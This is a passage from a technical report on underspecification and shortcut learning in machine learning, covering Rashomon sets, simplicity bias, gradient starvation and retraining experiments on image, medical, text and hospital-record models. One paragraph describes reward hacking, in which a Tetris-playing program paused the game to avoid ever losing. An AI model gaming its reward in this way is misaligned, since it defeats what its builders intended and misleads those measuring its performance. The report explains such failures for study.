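Statisticians knew long before deep learning that different models can predict almost equally well. Breiman (2001) called this the *Rashomon effect*, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses agree on the facts of a crime but tell very different stories about it. In his example, an equation predicts an outcome from five variables chosen out of 30. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and many of the resulting equations usually have errors within 1 per cent of the lowest. Each equation suggests that a different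 set of variables matters.

Breiman found the same thing in other kinds of model. Removing 2 or 3 per cent of the data could produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. When he trained a small neural network 100 times from random starting points, he got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, admits that he noticed only after finishing the underspecification study that Breiman had already run a small version of the same experiment.

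Breiman used the Rashomon effect to argue against drawing explanations from a single well-fitting model. As Rudin (2025) puts it in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, if many different models are equally good, a statistician can't determine which of them generated the data.

According to D'Amour, underspecification has increased as models have become more accurate, because researchers made them more accurate by searching much larger classes of models. One might expect greater accuracy alone to reduce the effect, since fewer models should be highly accurate than roughly accurate.

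#### Rashomon sets

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turned the effect into something measurable. They start with a reference model *f*₀ and a tolerance ε, and define the *Rashomon set* as all the models in the class whose expected loss is at most ε above the reference model's:

{*f* in *F* : *R*(*f*) ≤ *R*(*f*₀) + ε}.

If *f*₀ is the best model in the class, this is much the same as *F*\*. They then measure how far a model relies on a variable by scrambling that variable, so that it carries no information about the answer, and dividing the model's new loss by its old one. A ratio of 1 means the model doesn't rely on the variable.

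In the hospital example, scrambling the marks raises the error rate of the rule that follows the mark from 10 per cent to 50 per cent, a ratio of 5. The lung rule has a ratio of 1, and the other two rules in the table have a ratio of 3. Reliance on the mark therefore ranges from 1 to 5 among these equally accurate rules. Fisher and colleagues call such a range *model class reliance*. A team that measured only its own model might get a ratio of 1 and conclude that the mark was useless for prediction, even though another team's model with the same score depended on it completely.

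They developed ways to compute the range for certain simpler classes of model, but computing it for neural networks remained an unsolved problem. Builders therefore usually have to sample *F*\* by retraining, and may miss some of its worst members.

#### Predictive multiplicity

A Rashomon set can contain models that use different variables and still give everyone the same answer. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, are concerned with models that give the same person different answers. A problem has *predictive multiplicity* if models with almost equal error conflict on at least some of the examples. They measure this in two ways, starting from a baseline model:

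- *Ambiguity* is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one of the competing models.
- *Discrepancy* is the largest share whose predictions would change if the builders switched to a single competing model.

In a set of criminal records from the United States used to predict who will reoffend, a model only 1 per cent less accurate than the best one disagreed with it about over 17 per cent of people. For 44 per cent of people, the prediction depended on which of the equally defensible models within that 1 per cent margin the builders happened to pick.

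Marx and colleagues also prove a limit on discrepancy. For a yes-or-no question, two models can conflict on an example only if exactly one of them is wrong there. The number of conflicts therefore can't exceed the total number of errors the two make:

discrepancy ≤ 2*R*(*f*₀) + ε.

Each hospital rule is wrong on 10 per cent of the original images, so any two can conflict on at most 20 per cent of them. The mark rule and the lung rule conflict on 18 per cent.

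This limit applies only to data like the training data. At the new hospital with A's scanner, the same two rules give conflicting predictions for half the patients. Two models that make no errors on the training distribution must agree on every example from it, but they may still conflict on any input outside it. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) distinguish Rashomon sets and predictive multiplicity, which concern the data the builders have, from underspecification, which in their usage concerns what equally good models do on other data. A builder who finds no predictive multiplicity therefore can't conclude that the pipeline is fully specified.

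### Why more of the same data can't break the tie

In a test set of 1,000 images from the two hospitals, the scores of the mark rule and the lung rule will typically differ by about 1.3 percentage points, because one rule will by chance be right more often on the 180 or so images on which they disagree. With 100,000 images, the typical gap is about 0.13 points. The gap shrinks with more data because the two rules are equally accurate on the distribution that the data come from.

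Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version of this in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*. They consider a learner that has only passively collected data and must predict the effects of *interventions*, which are deliberate changes to part of the input. Suppose two candidate models both fit everything the learner could ever observe, but give different answers for a share *r* of the possible interventions. Whatever the learner predicts, it must disagree with at least one of the candidates on a share of *r*/2 or more. The data look the same whichever candidate is true, so they can't determine which one the learner should match. A larger dataset doesn't lower the *r*/2 limit because, as with patient groups missing from an archive, more data can't supply a combination of features that never occurs at the source.

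Khanzadeh and colleagues demonstrated underspecification with images of three coloured handwritten digits. Digits of 5 or more counted as large and were close to red, while smaller digits were close to green. One digit served as a pointer that selected one of the other two, and the network had to classify the selected digit as large or small. It could do this by recognising the digits' shapes or by using their colours, and no image in the collection could show which method it used.

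Networks trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on the held-out test. Khanzadeh and colleagues then edited one digit at a time, by recolouring it or swapping it for another. The networks' answers conflicted with the shape rule on 26 per cent of these edits, as often as the colour rule's answers did, so the networks had learned to use colour. Once the researchers gave one training digit in ten a random colour, adding more training images reduced the error on edited images to 3 per cent.

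### What does shrink the near-optimal set

Builders can rule out some of the models that perform equally well on the existing data by finding or creating data in which the cues lead to different predictions, or by using knowledge that isn't in the data.

#### New environments

Suppose the hospital team adds 200 images from the new hospital with A's scanner. The lung rule stays at 90 per cent on the enlarged collection, and the mark rule drops to about 83 per cent, so it is no longer in *F*\*. But the rule that requires both the mark and the lung sign also stays at 90 per cent, because every image from that hospital has the mark. Only data from a hospital with B's scanner, or from patients who break the link between mark and illness at the original hospitals, would expose the combined rule.

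A new environment therefore rules out only the models that fail in it. The team also has to know which images to look for, and most spurious cues are harder to spot than a mark in the corner.

#### Interventions

If no hospital has the right images, the team can sometimes make them. It could erase A's mark from an X-ray or replace it with B's and see whether the model's answer changes, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers on their COVID-19 images. If it does, the model relies on the mark. The team could also train the model on the edited images, keeping the original diagnosis as the label because editing the mark doesn't change the patient's condition.

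Khanzadeh and colleagues developed a procedure that chooses such tests efficiently. It keeps a set of candidate explanations of the network that fit the observed images, runs an edit on which two of them disagree, and discards the candidates that predicted the wrong response. It stops when no permitted edit can distinguish the remaining candidates. If the correct explanation was among the original candidates, all the remaining ones must agree with the network, within a small tolerance, on every permitted edit, including those nobody has tried. On the coloured digits, the procedure needed an average of 13.6 edits per image.

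The guarantee depends heavily on that condition. The researchers also built networks with a hidden route that none of the candidates included. When the tests involved changing values inside these networks, up to 97 per cent of the certificates were wrong, and the procedure gave no warning, because it only tests points on which the candidates disagree. Twenty extra random tests exposed 69 per cent of the wrong certificates. The networks were also small and built so that each digit passed through one easily inspected unit, which is rarely true of networks in real use.

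#### Constraints

A constraint excludes some models without requiring new examples. The hospital team could crop the marks out of every image, or train the model to give the same answer regardless of which mark an image has. The epidemic forecaster can fix *D* at the value doctors have measured. A geneticist can prefer variants with a known biological effect over neighbouring variants that merely occur alongside them.

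Each of these depends on knowing something about the problem, and a mistaken constraint can exclude the right model. Teney and colleagues give the example of telling birds from cars, which should depend on the object's shape rather than the background texture. For traffic signs, a preference for colour over shape may be sensible. The two tasks would need opposite constraints, so no general-purpose rule for choosing between models that fit the data equally well can be right for both.

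Averaging the tied models is a common alternative because it needs no such knowledge. Breiman suggested it as a partial remedy, and it often improves the held-out score and makes the result more stable. D'Amour objects that averaging contradictory explanations rarely gives the right one. In the underspecification study, averages often did better on stress tests, but they could do worse than the best single model when the models varied widely. If seven of ten hospital models follow the mark, a majority vote follows it too.

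The coloured digits also complicate the contrast with structural failure. Both rules were perfect on the training distribution, so the data did not favour either, yet the networks learned colour rather than an even mixture of the two. If every training run produces the same defect, the data may favour the wrong rule, or the data may be neutral and the training procedure biased towards it.

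## Why training settles on shortcuts

In Khanzadeh and colleagues' experiment with coloured digits, the data favoured neither colour nor shape, so the networks' preference for colour must have come from the training procedure. Experiments on artificial data suggest that when several rules fit the data about equally well, training usually produces one that the network can learn easily.

### Where shortcuts fit among the possible rules

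A *shortcut* is a decision rule that relies on a spurious cue and passes the held-out test, but fails on data that differ from the training data in ways the builders care about. Geirhos and colleagues sort all possible rules into nested sets. Some rules fit the training data, some of those also pass the held-out test, and a still smaller set, the intended rules, also work on data that differ in these ways.

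Their example is a set of images that each show a star or a moon. In the training images, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons are also smaller. Several rules are possible:

| Rule | Training images | Held-out images | Objects moved | Objects resized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "star" if any pixel is white | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
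| Recall the label of each training image | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Go by location | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Count the white pixels | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Go by shape | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The last three rules are all in the near-optimal set. A small, fully connected network trained on these images learned the location rule. It did well on the held-out images but no better than guessing once the objects moved.

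According to Geirhos and colleagues, which rule a network learns depends on its architecture, its training data, the loss, and the method that adjusts its parameters. Together these make up the *inductive bias*, the assumptions that make some rules easier to learn than others.

### Simplicity bias

*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of ordinary training to find simple rules. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) tested for it using cues whose simplicity could be measured. Each example consisted of 50 numbers, any one of which was enough to identify the class. The first number was positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single cut separated the two. Each of the other 49 numbers fell into one of five bands that alternated between the classes, so a rule based on one of these numbers needed four cuts.

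The researchers tested which numbers a trained network used by shuffling some of them between examples, so that those numbers no longer matched the class. Shuffling the simple number reduced the networks to guessing, while shuffling all 49 of the others made no difference. The networks could learn the bands, and did so perfectly when the researchers removed the simple number from the data. Even when 249 of the numbers were complex and one was simple, the networks used only the simple one.

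Shah and colleagues found the same thing with images. They placed a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car for one class, and a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck for the other. Four standard image networks relied only on the digit. One of them distinguished the cars from the trucks with 95.4 per cent accuracy when it had only the photographs.

An easy cue can displace harder ones even if it is less accurate. In another test, the researchers made the simple number ambiguous for a tenth of the examples, which limited any rule based on it alone to 95 per cent accuracy. The other numbers, now with seven bands each, still identified the class perfectly. The researchers tried 180 combinations of training settings for each network, but the networks still used only the simple number and scored 94 to 95 per cent on new examples. They scored 98 per cent or more on the training examples,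 so they must have memorised many of the ambiguous ones, which left few errors to correct by learning the bands. Training therefore produced a rule about five percentage points less accurate than the best one available, and a strict tolerance would exclude it from the near-optimal set.

#### Why simple rules come first

Training may settle on shortcuts because far more settings of a network's parameters produce simple rules than complex ones. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) studied this with images of plain shapes in which colour, size, shape and orientation all matched the label. They trained three very different kinds of network, ten times each from random starting points, and tested them on images in which the cues conflicted. Colour was by far the dominant cue for all three.

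To measure how complex each cue was, they looked for the smallest network that could learn to classify the training images by that cue alone:

| Cue | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
| Size | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | More than 273,000 |

Their explanation uses a result from information theory. If someone sets a network's parameters at random, the probability that it computes a particular function *f* is at most about

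2^(−*aK*(*f*) + *b*),

where *K*(*f*) is the length in bits of the shortest description of *f*, and *a* and *b* are constants. If *a* is 1, a function that takes ten more bits to describe has a limit about 1,000 times lower.

Scimeca and colleagues then took networks that already used a particular cue, disturbed their parameters and trained them again. Networks that used colour went back to it even after a large disturbance, while networks that used shape, size or orientation increasingly switched to colour as the disturbance grew. This supports the idea that colour-based solutions take up more of the parameter space. But the results only partly match the cues' complexity, because networks that used shape withstood larger disturbances than those that used size, even though shape needs more parameters. The formula also describes random parameters, whereas the changes made by training are far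 from random.

The preference was weaker on photographs of faces in which ethnicity, gender and age all matched the label. The networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, but none was dominant. None explained the networks' perfect accuracy either, so they probably also used a cue that nobody had labelled. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data because features are easier to define there. The strongest evidence for an extreme bias therefore comes from data that researchers designed to reveal it.

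### Gradient starvation

*Gradient starvation* is another possible explanation. A network changes its parameters in response to its errors, so once it has learned an easy cue that removes most of those errors, little remains to make it learn a harder cue.

A model with two weights is enough to show this. Suppose it has to tell ill patients (*y* = 1) from well ones (*y* = −1) by a scanner mark and a lung sign. Both cues always match the diagnosis in training, but the mark is three times as strong, with a value of 3*y* against *y* for the lung sign. With weights *w*₁ for the mark and *w*₂ for the lung sign, the score for the right answer is

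*m* = 3*w*₁ + *w*₂.

The model gives the right answer a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−*m*)), as in ordinary logistic regression. The probability left over for the wrong answer is the error signal:

*q* = 1 / (1 + e^*m*).

A training step of size η adds 3η*q* to *w*₁ and η*q* to *w*₂. Both weights depend on the same error signal, which the mark reduces quickly. The table compares this model with one trained on the lung sign alone. Both models start with weights of zero, and training time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size, assuming very small steps.

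| Training time | Error signal, both cues | Lung weight, both cues | Error signal, lung sign only | Lung weight, lung sign only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 2.18 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.69 | 0.010 | 4.57 |

At time 100, the model trained on both cues has a weight of 2.07 on the mark and 0.69 on the lung sign. At a hospital whose scanner leaves no mark, it gives the right diagnosis a probability of 67 per cent, compared with 99 per cent for the model trained on the lung sign alone. If the mark points the wrong way, the score is −3 × 2.07 + 0.69, or about −5.5, and the right diagnosis gets a probability of 0.4 per cent. The lung weight would eventually reach 4.57, but only after about 70 quadrillion times as much training, so training for longer is not a practical fix.

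The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which describes a similar effect for common and rare features. If one feature appears in every example of a class and another in only some, the network learns the common one first, which slows its learning of the rare one.

In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), researchers at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, and elsewhere proved a version of the result for very wide networks, whose output is roughly a linear function of their parameters. Let *s*₁ be the strength of the stronger of two features, and *z*₂\* the trained network's response to the weaker one. If the two features overlap slightly in the training examples, then

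d*z*₂\* / d(*s*₁²) < 0.

In other words, making the strong feature stronger reduces what the network learns about the weak one.

They also trained a network with 500 hidden neurons to separate two groups of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network used both the horizontal and the vertical position. When the researchers shifted the points slightly so that a line could just separate them, the network used only the horizontal position. Training for longer and changing the architecture did not restore its use of the vertical position.

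If fading errors are the cause, keeping them from fading should help. The researchers tested this with a penalty on large scores, which stops a network from becoming very confident on the basis of one cue. They coloured handwritten digits so that colour matched the label for 80 or 90 per cent of the training images but only 10 per cent of the test images. An ordinary network scored 23.7 per cent on the test images, and one with the penalty scored 68.4 per cent. Both had learned the colours, since both scored 9.4 per cent on test images that contained only colour, but the network with the penalty had evidently also learned much more about shape.

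This supports the explanation, but the digits were an imperfect test of it. The task gave a quarter of the images wrong labels, so shape could predict the label at most 75 per cent of the time, less often than colour did in training. The task's design therefore partly caused the ordinary network's failure. The researchers also used the test images to choose the strength of the penalty, which probably made the result look better than it should.

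Gradient starvation can be useful when the easy cue stays reliable. The Mila researchers suggest that ignoring weaker features may keep a network from overfitting to them. Animals sometimes learn in a similar way. Geirhos and colleagues mention the *blocking effect*, in which an animal that has learned to expect food after a flash of light may fail to learn that a second signal predicts food equally well.

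### Architecture and pretraining

How easy a rule is to learn depends partly on the model's architecture. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, which Geirhos and colleagues say would prevent it from learning the location rule for stars and moons. But it may still learn other shortcuts.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *One-Pixel Shortcut*, changed a single pixel in each training image of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Every image in a class had the same pixel set to the same colour. They wanted a way to make photographs useless to anyone who trained a model on them without permission. These are the networks' accuracies on unaltered test images, in per cent:

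| Network | Trained on original images | Trained on altered images |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 (convolutional) | 70.3 | 22.2 |
| ResNet-18 (convolutional) | 94.0 | 15.6 |
| DenseNet-121 (convolutional) | 94.1 | 11.5 |
| CVT-7-4 (vision transformer) | 87.5 | 18.2 |

Guessing would give 10 per cent. The rest of each picture was intact, and a ResNet-18 trained on the originals classified 99.5 per cent of the altered training images correctly, so a rule that recognised the objects was available, but training did not reach it. Wu and colleagues found that the network trained on altered images had moved much less far from its starting parameters when it reached 90 per cent training accuracy than the network trained on the originals had. They take this as a sign that training stops at a nearby solution when there is one.

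If distance matters, a network that starts with the harder cue should be more likely to keep it. Shah and colleagues tested this by training a network on the seven-band numbers alone. They then mixed its parameters with random ones in various proportions and continued training with the simple number included. When at least half of the mixture was random, the trained network used only the simple number. With a larger share of pretrained parameters, it kept some reliance on the bands, but even the fully pretrained network began to use the simple number too.

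Wu and colleagues had less success. They pretrained a ResNet-18 on the original photographs, but it still relied on the pixel after fine-tuning on the altered ones, possibly because of forgetting during fine-tuning. Pretraining on a harder cue seems to give only partial protection, and builders need to know which cue that is and have data that isolate it.

### Why random seeds still matter

Even if training favours the easiest cue, runs that start from different random numbers can learn different rules. Several cues can be equally easy, and the starting point can then determine which one the model learns.

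Shah and colleagues compared the two situations. In one dataset, every number had five bands, so all the cues were equally simple. Networks with different random starts relied on different numbers. Each network was only about 75 per cent accurate because it had so few training examples, but the networks made different mistakes, so averaging ten of them raised accuracy by about 20 per cent. The other dataset had one simple but unreliable number alongside complex, reliable ones. Every network used the simple number and made the same mistakes, so averaging left accuracy at 75 per cent.

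A small initial difference between two cues soon stops mattering in the two-weight model, but it can persist in a network with hidden layers. Suppose the cues are equally strong and their weights start at 0.01 and 0.02. In the two-weight model, each step adds the same amount to both weights, so they soon become almost equal. In a network with hidden layers, a cue's effect depends on several parameters multiplied together, and each tends to grow faster when the others are large. A cue that starts with twice the effect of another can therefore keep or extend its lead until the errors are gone and learning stops.

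So simplicity bias narrows the choice of rules, and randomness can determine which of the remaining rules a model learns. Shah and colleagues' experiment is good evidence for this, but only in small networks trained on artificial data. In real photographs, nobody can list all the cues or check which are equally easy to learn. Teney and colleagues also found that different random starts don't always produce significantly different models. If ten runs agree, they may all have learned either the intended rule or the same shortcut.

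### Language models and reinforcement learning

Models also learn shortcuts from text. Geirhos and colleagues describe a test in which BERT, a language model from 2018, had to choose the statement that completed an argument. It did better than chance partly by relying on words such as "not", which happened to be more common in right answers. When researchers removed such patterns from the test, BERT did no better than chance. Its pretraining on a large body of general text had not prevented this. But BERT is far less capable than current language models, so the result is weak evidence of how often they rely on such cues.

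In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns by trial and error to get a high score, called a reward. It can get the reward without doing what its builders wanted, which researchers call *reward hacking*. In a 2013 experiment, a program meant to play Tetris paused the game just before losing, so that it never lost. This is closer to a structural failure than to a tie between equally good rules, because pausing scored better than losing on the program's measure, which means the measure itself was wrong.

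Robots that learn in simulation can have a problem more like the star-and-moon example. They may adapt to details of the simulated world, such as its lighting, and then fail in the real one. Randomly varying the simulation's colours, sizes, textures and lighting helps a lot, because rules that depend on those details then stop working during training.

### Who decides what counts as a shortcut?

Calling a rule a shortcut assumes that a different rule was intended, though the builders may never have written that rule down. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". They recount an anecdote about rats that seemed to navigate a maze by telling apart subtle colours but were actually smelling the paint. The rats had solved the maze, and smelling the paint was a shortcut only because the researchers wanted to study colour vision. One could likewise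 argue that a network that sorts stars from moons by location has solved its task, since location separates the two in its training data.

A declared domain provides a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's intuition. If builders declare the classifier fit for stars and moons anywhere in an image, the location rule fails on part of that domain, and a test can measure how badly. If they declare it fit only for images laid out like the training set, the location rule is acceptable.

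Amazon's experimental hiring tool shows why it matters to state what a model is for. The tool learned from past hiring decisions and came to favour men. Removing applicants' names didn't help, because the tool could infer gender from other details, such as the name of a women's college. Favouring men may have predicted past decisions accurately, but Amazon wanted the tool to find strong candidates, and for that purpose gender was a spurious cue.

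This standard applies to a model's results, not to whether it reasons as a person would. In medicine, builders may want a model to find a rule that doctors don't use, and such a rule isn't a shortcut if it works throughout the declared domain.

The reply depends on how precisely the builders declared the model's domain. For example, "fit for chest X-rays" doesn't make clear whether images from a new make of scanner are included. If the model fails on those images, a hospital could blame the failure on a shortcut, while the builders could say the hospital used the model outside its domain.

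## Experiments on underspecified training pipelines

Developers can check a training pipeline for underspecification by training the same model several times and seeing whether the copies behave alike. D'Amour and colleagues did this in 2020 with models for photographs, medical images, text and hospital records.

### The retraining protocol

The procedure has three steps:

1. Train a model several times on the same data, changing only something that shouldn't matter. This is usually the random seed, a number that determines things like the model's starting parameters.
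2. Check that all the copies score about equally well on the held-out test, which makes them members of the near-optimal set.
3. Run stress tests, each of which checks one required behaviour that the held-out test doesn't cover, and measure how much the copies differ.

The evidence for underspecification is the spread in stress-test scores between copies of a model trained by the same pipeline. If every copy falls from 90 to 70 per cent, the test may instead be harder, or the failure may be structural.

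D'Amour and colleagues also checked whether the held-out score predicted the stress-test score. If copies with slightly better held-out scores had done better on the stress tests too, calling the copies "equally good" would have been imprecise. They then checked whether the differences between copies were systematic, because a small test set can make identical models look different by chance.

They used three types of stress test:

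- A *stratified* test divides ordinary test data into groups, such as skin types, and scores each group separately.
- A *shifted* test uses data that differ from the training data in a particular way, such as photographs from a new make of camera.
- A *contrastive* test compares matched inputs that differ in one respect. For example, a tester might change "he" to "she" in a sentence and see whether the model's answer changes when it shouldn't.

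Changing the seed explores only a small part of the set of near-optimal models. Changing other routine choices, such as the size of the training steps, might produce more varied models. A large spread across seeds is therefore good evidence that a pipeline is underspecified, but a small spread doesn't rule this out.

### Photographs of everyday objects

D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, 50 times on ImageNet with different seeds. They also fine-tuned a larger network, BiT, 30 times, each time from the same pretrained parameters. They stress-tested the networks on ImageNet pictures with the strongest level of several distortions, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

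| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, held-out | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The scores of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's ImageNet score also did not reliably predict its score on any of the distorted sets, so choosing the copy with the best held-out score would in effect leave its performance on distorted images to chance.

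These results are less alarming for a builder whose users won't have pixelated images. A model that gets only a fifth of such pictures right is unfit for use on them, whichever seed produced it. On ObjectNet, which is closer to ordinary use, the standard deviation was at most half a percentage point. This small spread was still larger than chance would explain, because the researchers rarely got differences as large when they shuffled the errors at random between copies.

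Pairs of ResNet-50 copies gave different answers for 16 per cent of ImageNet pictures and 51 per cent of ObjectNet pictures. The gap between these figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because models that make more errors have more chances to disagree. The copies were wrong on about 24 per cent of ImageNet and 74 per cent of ObjectNet, so they disagreed at about two-thirds of the error rate on both.

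### Retinal and skin images

The medical models were deliberately specialised. One detected diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, and the other identified skin conditions. Both started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, and D'Amour and colleagues made ten copies of each that differed only in the random numbers used to start fine-tuning.

#### A new camera

The retinal model's training images came from the United States and India and were taken with four types of camera. The stress test used a fifth type. Such a model would be especially useful in clinics with few doctors, which may well have different equipment.

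The copies' AUCs varied more on images from the new camera than on the held-out test set. Some extra variation was expected because the new camera had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the held-out set. After accounting for this difference, the researchers still found more variation than chance would readily explain (*p* = 0.007).

They also compared two copies' *calibration*, which is how well predicted risks match actual rates of disease. If a model is well calibrated, about 30 per cent of the patients it rates at 30 per cent risk have the disease. The two copies' calibration was nearly identical on the four familiar cameras but clearly different on the new one. If a clinic referred every patient above a fixed risk to a specialist, the choice of seed could change how many it referred.

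#### Skin types

For the skin model, the researchers divided the ordinary test set by Fitzpatrick skin type and measured how often each copy's top diagnosis was right. Accuracy varied more between copies within some skin types than overall. To check whether smaller group sizes alone explained this, they shuffled the skin-type labels many times and counted how often random groups of the same size varied as much.

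| Skin type | Images | Share of shuffles with at least as much variation |
|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 29% |
| III | 2,619 | 54% |
| IV | 798 | 3% |
| V | 109 | 42% |

Only the type IV result stands out, and it is uncertain because four independent tests have about an 11 per cent chance of producing at least one figure of 3 per cent or lower by luck. The researchers call the result exploratory. The type V group was also too small to show much about the darkest skin in the table.

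#### An accidental specialist inside a deliberate one

The retinal model is a deliberate specialist, but it can also be limited by accident within its domain. Suppose its builders declare it fit for any clinic's retinal camera and set a minimum accuracy. One copy might reach that accuracy on the new camera while another falls short. The second copy would then be an accidental specialist in the four familiar cameras.

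The hypothetical skin classifier at the start of this report had an accidental limit because its archive contained so few photographs of dark skin. In these experiments, every copy is trained on the same archive, yet a copy's limits can depend on its random seed. Narrowing the task to retinas doesn't prevent this, because cameras, patients and clinics still vary in ways that the held-out test may not cover. The ten-copy experiments provide stronger evidence of this dependence on the seed for cameras than for skin types.

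### Gender stereotypes in language models

D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the largest standard version of BERT five times on the same text, then fine-tuned each of the five models 20 times for each task. The resulting 100 models per task let them separate the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning.

One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. For each profession, the researchers compared the model's ratings for pairs such as these:

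similarity("a woman is walking", "a doctor is walking") − similarity("a man is walking", "a doctor is walking").

The result should be about zero if the model doesn't associate doctors with either gender. The researchers calculated it for many professions and correlated the results with the percentage of women in each profession in the United States. A high correlation means that the model's ratings follow real employment patterns, even though nothing in the sentences justifies using those patterns.

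The second task was to work out whom a pronoun refers to. The test sentences contained enough information to identify the right person without relying on whether a job is usually done by men or women.

| | Sentence similarity | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the task itself | 0.87–0.90 | 0.960–0.965 |
| Correlation with employment figures | 0.3–0.7 | 0.26–0.51 |
| Rank correlation between the two | 0.21 | 0.08 |

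Copies that did almost equally well at their task therefore relied on stereotypes to very different degrees. For pronouns, the range was about as wide as earlier researchers had found across different types of model (0.31 to 0.55). The weak rank correlations also show that a model can do the task well without relying heavily on gender.

Some of the difference was present after pretraining. Fine-tuned copies of the same pretrained model tended to resemble each other, especially on pronouns. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model can therefore inherit a tendency that came from someone else's random seed, and anyone who retrains only the last stage would underestimate the range of possible results. The experiment included only five pretraining runs, so it gives at best a rough idea of that range.

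The researchers also gave the five pretrained models StereoSet, a test of stereotypes about gender, profession, race and religion. Their overall scores differed by up to 3.35 points, more than the gap between the top six models on the test's public leaderboard at the time. Those six differed in size, design and training data. Someone comparing one copy of each could therefore mistake a difference caused by the seed for one caused by the design.

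#### Other shortcuts in text

Another task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All 100 copies scored between 83.4 and 84.4 per cent on held-out examples from the types of text used in training. The stress tests included HANS, which detects models that label a sentence as following from another because it uses the same words. Others added spelling mistakes or irrelevant phrases such as "and true is true".

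The copies varied substantially more on most of these tests than on the held-out examples. The rank correlation between held-out accuracy and accuracy on HANS was only 0.07. For spelling mistakes it was 0.40 to 0.43, so the held-out score was sometimes informative. A copy that did well on one stress test didn't usually do well on tests of other behaviours, so builders can't choose a generally reliable copy by testing one requirement.

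D'Amour and colleagues used different seeds to train 20 versions of word2vec, an older kind of language model that represents each word as a list of numbers. All the models associated certain words strongly with gender. On three tests of racial associations, however, whether a model had a statistically significant association often depended on the seed. The data and training method seem to have determined the gender associations but not all of the racial ones.

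### Kidney injury in hospital patients

The last case is a model that Tomašev and colleagues published in 2019. Every six hours, it estimates a hospital patient's risk of acute kidney injury within the next 48 hours. D'Amour and colleagues used records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They trained 15 copies of the model, using five seeds for each of three kinds of *recurrent unit*, the part of the network that carries information from one time step to the next.

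The records contain information about how the hospital works as well as about patients' kidneys. Doctors diagnose kidney injury from changes in creatinine, a substance in the blood. Most patients have it measured in a routine morning test, while patients who need closer monitoring have extra tests later in the day. The overall rate of kidney injury hardly changes through the day, but it is higher among patients whose doctors ordered an evening test:

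| Time | Creatinine readings | Rate of kidney injury, all records | Rate among those with a reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight–6 a.m. | 332,743 | 2.2% | 6.2% |
| 6 a.m.–noon | 320,068 | 2.2% | 5.4% |
| Noon–6 p.m. | 89,379 | 2.3% | 8.8% |
| 6 p.m.–midnight | 67,765 | 2.4% | 9.2% |

The time of a test is therefore a cue that helps at these hospitals but might fail at one with a different routine. To see how far the copies relied on it, the researchers moved each patient's whole record to a different time of day. In another experiment, they also removed the blood tests that weren't directly relevant to diagnosing kidney injury. These changes should have little effect on a model that used only physiological signs, though its predictions might change slightly because kidney function varies during the day and the removed tests contain some medical information.

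They scored the copies by the area under the precision–recall curve, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of cases the model detects. Higher scores are better. These are the results for midnight to 6 a.m., averaged here over the five seeds for each kind of unit.

| Recurrent unit | Average, original records | Average, both changes | Gap between best and worst seed, original | Gap, both changes |
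|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRU | 34.7 | 32.5 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| UGRNN | 34.7 | 33.4 | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| LSTM | 35.5 | 34.0 | 0.21 | 0.53 |

Across all 15 copies, the gap between best and worst grew from 1.21 to 1.96 points. Most of this came from the choice of recurrent unit. The SRU and UGRNN copies were level on the original records but nearly a point apart after the changes. The builders could not have seen this difference in the original scores, although a recurrent unit is arguably part of a model's design rather than an arbitrary detail like a seed.

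Seeds had a small effect on average scores but a larger effect on which patients received warnings. The researchers compared two LSTM copies that differed only in their seed. When they moved early-morning records to the afternoon and removed the extra blood tests, one copy raised 394 new alarms and the other 764. Only 103 of these alarms matched between the two copies in both patient and time. These numbers are small compared with the hundreds of thousands of readings, but each alarm could affect a patient's treatment.

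In a preliminary run, the researchers trained an LSTM without the time of day as an input, and it did about as well as the other models on the held-out test. An extra output added to this network could still predict the time with 85 per cent accuracy, so other items in the records contain much of the same information.

### Why held-out accuracy often does predict accuracy elsewhere

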